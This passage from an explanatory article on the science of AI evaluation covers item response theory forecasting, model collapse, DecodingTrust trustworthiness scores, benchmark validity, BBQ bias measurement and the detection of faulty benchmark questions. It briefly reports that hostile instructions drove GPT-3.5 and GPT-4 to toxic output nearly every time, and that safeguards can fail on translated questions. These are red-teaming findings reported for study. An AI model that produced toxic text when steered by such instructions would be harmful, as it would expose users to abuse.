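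They also estimated ability from a benchmark's easier questions and used it to predict performance on the harder ones. The predictions were close, but the researchers already knew how difficult the harder questions were from other models' answers. They acknowledge that the method needs such answers in advance, so it is limited to established benchmarks. The straight-line trend in ability up to a billion parameters also may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

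Calibration may also be unreliable. A human exam can have thousands of candidates, whereas a benchmark may have far more questions than models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks and compared four ways of estimating the theory's parameters. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve (in practice, they often cluster).

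Truong and colleagues recognise the shortage of models and use probabilities to get more information from each one. In their simulations of the simplest version of the theory, two models were enough to recover the difficulties almost exactly, compared with at least 64 when they used only right and wrong answers. But this was an easy test, because the simulated probabilities came from the theory's own formula with very little noise. Probabilities also don't solve the problem of clustered abilities. Many of the 6,612 checkpoints are snapshots of the same model at different points in training, so they are less varied than 6,612 separate models would be.

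Three of the critics, Jiang, Xiao and Zhang, joined Koyejo and Truong in writing *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which calls for evaluators to publish results question by question. So the two sides disagree about when item response theory works rather than whether to use it. Other studies have found further limits. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds error bars to the estimated abilities of 12 models on a standard leaderboard and finds that only a small fraction of model pairs are statistically distinguishable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that a question's estimated properties sometimes change when the question is translated.

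It is also unclear what θ measures. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the "capabilities" that similar statistical models extract from benchmark scores are often little more than proxies for model size. This need not matter for forecasting scores, but it is a reason not to call θ "reasoning". On present evidence, item response theory is an efficient way to estimate how another model of a familiar kind will do on a familiar test. It is much less certain to work for a new leading model facing questions that no earlier model could answer.

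### Model collapse

All these forecasts could fail if the quality of training data changes. The internet is filling with AI-generated text and images, and future models will train on some of them. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that models trained on earlier models' output would represent the original data less and less accurately, a process they called model collapse and press reports compared to inbreeding.

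Most of the early experiments threw away all existing data after each generation and trained the next model only on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a paper from a large group that included Koyejo, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made the models' error on the original kind of story rise with each generation. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this was a test of keeping the original data rather than of keeping human writing.)

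Accumulation also gives each new model more data, which could have explained the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on equally large sets made up only of the latest model's output. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

For linear regression, the group proved that the error stays bounded. Let E₁ be the error of the first model, which is σ²d/(T − d − 1) for *T* examples with *d* inputs each and noise of variance σ². After *n* generations the error is

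Replacing: E₁ × n

Accumulating: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6

Each generation adds fresh noise to the data. If new data replace the old, all of that noise passes to the next model and the errors add up. If the data accumulate, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, so it shifts the model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's if the data are replaced and 1.63 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times, even if nobody adds new real data.

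The bound applies to a model's average error, and a model can do well on average while losing rare kinds of data. Something like this happened when the group trained image models on photographs of faces. Accumulating data greatly slowed the damage, but the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated, and they could not explain the difference.

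Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argued that much of the debate comes from people using "model collapse" to mean different things. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in average error, error that grows without limit, loss of rare data, and a change in the scaling law. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

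In the position paper, which Koyejo also presented in an invited talk at a 2025 workshop on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues forecast no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. Their reason is that developers keep their old data, add to them and filter them better. They expect models to lose some rare data, but leave open how much. (Koyejo had earlier worked on a "diversity coefficient", a measure of how varied a training set is.) They reached this forecast by giving more weight to studies whose conditions they considered realistic. One such condition is that data accumulate, as in the 2024 paper Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote. The assumption is reasonable, but the forecast is a judgement by participants in the dispute. They also acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out how accumulation affects the other kinds of collapse, such as the loss of rare data.

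According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result in 2024: as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This doesn't contradict the bounded-error result, because a model's error can stop falling without rising. But it would be a problem for a developer who is counting on more data to produce a better model.

Later papers have mostly accepted the complaint about definitions and proposed their own conditions for collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to averaging over many hypothetical sequences of models, since a developer can train only one, and studies how likely a single sequence is to collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In its mathematical setting, a model can train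 entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data trace back only to stable sources.

The most direct reply, *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), accepts that average performance may stabilise but argues that model collapse threatens low-resource communities, whose languages and cultures have little data to begin with. The paper acknowledges that it mixes two of the eight definitions, the changed scaling law and the loss of rare data. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect the loss of rare data, so the two position papers disagree less about what will happen than about how alarming it is.

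## What a trustworthiness or capability score shows

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score still leaves open what the score measures. This is hardest to settle for qualities such as fairness or safety, which nobody can observe directly. In 2023 Koyejo took part in one of the first broad attempts to score them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Five were toxic language, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and moral judgement. The other three concerned robustness: to text that someone has altered to fool the model, to unfamiliar styles and topics, and to misleading worked examples. (Koyejo and two of his co-authors are among the founders of Virtue AI, which sells such tests.)

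### DecodingTrust's eight scores

The researchers tested the models under ordinary conditions and again with hostile instructions. In one toxicity test, they had each model continue about 1,200 harmless pieces of text, 25 times each. GPT-3.5 wrote something toxic at least once for 1.2% of the texts, and GPT-4 for 0.3%. With hostile instructions, the figures rose to 99% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to mislead, perhaps because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

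These percentages also depend on the metric. A model that writes something toxic in one of every six attempts will do so at least once in 25 attempts about 99% of the time. GPT-3.5's 99% could therefore mean that it misbehaved occasionally or almost always.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues tested versions from March 2023 and warned that their findings might not hold for later ones. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language models, describes DecodingTrust as one of the first holistic evaluations of proprietary models but calls it only a snapshot. The review also calls TrustLLM a snapshot. That 2024 framework covers more than a dozen models and adds truthfulness, transparency and accountability.

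The eight scores together probably don't measure a single property. Wang and colleagues list them separately, each out of 100, and no model came first on all of them. A simple average would be 75 for Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, 72 for GPT-3.5 and 69 for GPT-4. Llama 2 leads largely because it scored 100 for fairness. In the fairness test, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and it loses points if it predicts that they do more often for one group than for another. A model that predicted that nobody does would score 100. Four of the six small open models scored 100, and the researchers warn that a model can score high for fairness while predicting poorly.

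Any average also needs weights, and until someone chooses them, "trustworthiness" is a list of separate properties. Choosing them means deciding, for example, how many stereotyped answers are as bad as one leaked email address. Metric elicitation tries to recover this kind of trade-off from an expert.

### Scores that do not carry over

A robustness score describes only the model tested. In 2024, Schaeffer, Koyejo and others found that image attacks built on one model rarely worked on others. Even for a single model, a score can change with the setting. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022), a Google study that Koyejo co-wrote, examined two medical applications in which fairness in one setting failed to transfer to another.

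A hospital might adjust a diagnostic program until it misses the same share of cases in men and women, and a second hospital might then adopt it. The second hospital's patients may be older, the disease may be more common there, or its cameras may produce different images. Any of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If only the mix of patients has changed, the developer can give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new patients, but this won't help if the cameras are different.

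Schrouff and colleagues therefore proposed finding out what has changed before choosing a remedy. They used conditional independence tests, which in this example would compare patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis at the two hospitals. If their images still differ, the mix of patients can't fully explain the difference. In the real cases, the shifts were sometimes more complex than researchers usually assume, so a remedy for one kind of change may not restore fairness.

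Some benchmarks deliberately test models under distribution shift to reward those that don't rely on misleading clues. Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many of them can't do this. For instance, one program might tell cows from camels by the background, grass or sand, while another uses the animal's shape and is right 75% of the time.

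| How often the background matches the animal | Background program | Shape program |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training photographs) | 95% | 75% |
| 80% (mild shift) | 80% | 75% |
| 30% (severe shift) | 30% | 75% |

A benchmark with only the mild shift ranks the background program first, although it is the less robust of the two. A benchmark may have this flaw if models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on the new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and co-authors showed that a benchmark suited to detecting reliance on misleading clues should not show this pattern strongly, and found that most popular ones do. Someone who expects only mild shifts may still be better off with the background program, so such a benchmark can be a fair guide to usefulness but a poor test of robustness.

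### Reliability, validity and GPQA

Educational testers assess a score's reliability and validity separately. Reliability is how consistent the result is across repeated measurements. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the score. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight five times in a row is reliable, but its reading is weak evidence of how fit a person is.

Madaan, Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues studied reliability in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). They trained copies of one model that differed only in the random seed and measured how much the copies' scores varied. If two models' scores differ by less than the copies' scores do, their ranking may be due to chance. Item response theory, which Koyejo's group later used for forecasting, did little to reduce the variation between copies.

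*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), on which Koyejo was a senior author, argues that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same benchmark can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The first step is to decide whether the claim is about something that can be measured directly (a criterion), such as accuracy on the problems in an algebra textbook, or something that can't (a construct), such as mathematical reasoning. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

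*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a shorter guide for policymakers, reduces this to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Its main example is GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly.

The guide describes three claims that someone might base on a high GPQA score. The first is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, which GPQA mostly supports. The second is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general. That would need evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without a list of options. The third is that the model has general reasoning ability, which the score does little to support, according to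 the guide. The guide applies five kinds of validity to each claim, and they raise the following problems for the third.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Problem for "general reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | GPQA does not cover many types of reasoning |
| Criterion | Does it agree with an accepted standard? | Nobody has shown that scores match established reasoning tests |
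| Construct | Does it measure the intended property? | Multiple-choice questions may miss deeper analysis |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Logic puzzles and philosophy might give different results |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Readers may credit a model with expertise it lacks |

Even the first claim has a margin of error. A score of 65% on 448 questions could be about four percentage points too high or too low because of which questions the test happened to include.

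The framework's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of GPQA subjective. Collecting evidence about a construct that nobody has defined is also hard. Koyejo, Salaudeen and their co-author Angelina Wang held a workshop on AI measurement at Stanford, where participants responded to contentious statements by choosing where to stand in the room. According to Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), there was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or on whether such a property exists.

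Raji, Bender and colleagues had already made the general complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2022). They compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to show everything in the world, and argued that any set of questions is finite and specific, so it can't stand for general ability. Salaudeen and colleagues accept much of this but object to discarding a benchmark just because it fails to support the broadest claim, since it may still support a narrower one.

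Correct answers also don't necessarily show that a model reasoned soundly. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Koyejo and others found that giving a model worked examples with invalid logic improved its answers almost as much as giving it valid ones.

### A bias test that rewards spotting trick questions

BBQ is a widely used benchmark for social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is correct. A biased model might answer John, but so might an unbiased model that fails to notice the missing information and guesses. A biased model that is good at spotting trick questions will answer correctly and look unbiased. (A Taiwanese news report on the Stanford research, 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, gives the same explanation.)

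BBQ also has a bias score, which reflects whether a model's wrong answers fit the stereotype. An unbiased model that guesses does better on this measure, because some of its mistakes fit the stereotype and others go against it. On questions like this one, the score can't detect bias in a model that recognizes the trick, because that model makes no mistakes.

Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Koyejo, looked for this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After excluding eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, they measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks said to measure the same thing should produce more similar rankings than benchmarks said to measure different things.

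BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). DecodingTrust's fairness test also correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14, but the correlation was negative, so models with higher knowledge scores tended to do worse on fairness. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned about real income inequalities will predict different incomes for different groups and lose points for it.

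The problem went beyond these two tests. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, while reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another, and sharing this format predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did.

The BBQ correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so BBQ could easily correlate better with a more consistent group of benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks. If developers reduce bias while they improve reasoning, even a perfect bias test would correlate with reasoning. The wording of the questions is the better argument, but together with the correlation it gives good reason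 not to treat BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias alone. This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

*BenchMIRT*, published the same month by the research institute Ai2, reached a similar finding by a different method. It analysed how 100 models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning, and BBQ was much more closely associated with reasoning. However, neither dimension was specific to bias, and BBQ may have been grouped with reasoning partly because it has little in common with tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

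Desai and colleagues conclude that BBQ may measure reasoning instead of bias. The evidence better fits Ai2's view that one score can combine several signals, so such a finding doesn't necessarily make a benchmark flawed.

Translation can also undermine a safety score. Most safety benchmarks are in English, and 林 reports that a model's safeguards may fail when researchers translate the questions, which makes the translated test unreliable.

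### Finding faulty questions

A benchmark can also contain plain mistakes. On one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grading program accepted "$7" as the total price but rejected "$7.00".

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics to find flawed questions without reading them all. They started from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about a model's ability, the questions must all depend on a single ability, as in the simplest form of item response theory. Models that succeed on one question should then tend to succeed on the others, so a question that strong models fail and weak models pass is suspicious.

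The researchers measured this in three ways. The first is the average correlation between a question and each of the others. The second compares those correlations with what chance would produce, and the third is the correlation between answering the question correctly and total score. All three should be positive for a sound question. An expert reviews any question with a negative value.

In each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 questions that looked most suspicious by the first measure. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. These rates don't show how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, where another group had already labelled the faulty questions, no single measure found them all.

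Correcting errors in a benchmark can greatly change a model's ranking. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after another group revised the benchmark. The paper also cites an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) misreported this as one benchmark in twenty being invalid, but the figure is the share of invalid questions in a single benchmark.

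Even that figure depends on what counts as a fault. When the researchers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, they classed about 30 as invalid, counting grading errors. Nearly all of these were sound questions that the program had graded badly.

The method's main risk comes from its main assumption, that a benchmark tests a single ability. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions can be negatively correlated if a benchmark tests several. A valid question about a rare skill could then look faulty, and deleting every such question would make the test more consistent but narrower. Expert review guards against this, so the method is better suited to choosing which questions experts should inspect than to deciding which to remove.

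### What policymakers should ask for

The European Union's AI Act already refers to benchmarks as a way to decide which models pose systemic risks. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that invalid tests could make unsafe systems look safe, or lead to needless restrictions on safe ones. They recommend requiring developers of AI systems for critical areas such as healthcare to state, before deployment, which claims their tests support and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims.

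Koyejo co-wrote two broader proposals with large groups. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that AI testers should learn from fields such as aerospace and drug development, where testers connect their measurements to real-world performance and keep revising those measurements. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) calls on governments to base AI policy on evidence and to encourage the production of more.

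Better testing requires work from the people who build benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs* criticises a "publish-and-forget" culture, and Koyejo told Stanford HAI that reaction to the paper had been "mixed". Most benchmark makers agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. Other researchers want similar changes. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of large language model benchmarks, recommends that benchmark makers define what they are measuring and justify the claim that their benchmarks measure it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), by Batalis, a biologist at the policy centre CSET, raises almost the same questions about AI safety tests as Salaudeen's guide.

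*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that benchmarks don't capture how models "perform for the test", and that governments should oversee AI through inquiry instead.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives benchmarks more credit. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", meaning that they are broken but fixable, and led to progress anyway. In 2012, for example, a neural network's victory on the image benchmark ImageNet helped set off the boom in deep learning. ImageNet could be useful in this way without measuring "vision", because methods that did well on it tended to do well elsewhere, as Salaudeen and colleagues also accept. But a hospital deciding whether to use a particular model needs to know how often the model will be wrong about the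 hospital's own patients, which it can't learn from the model's high ranking.
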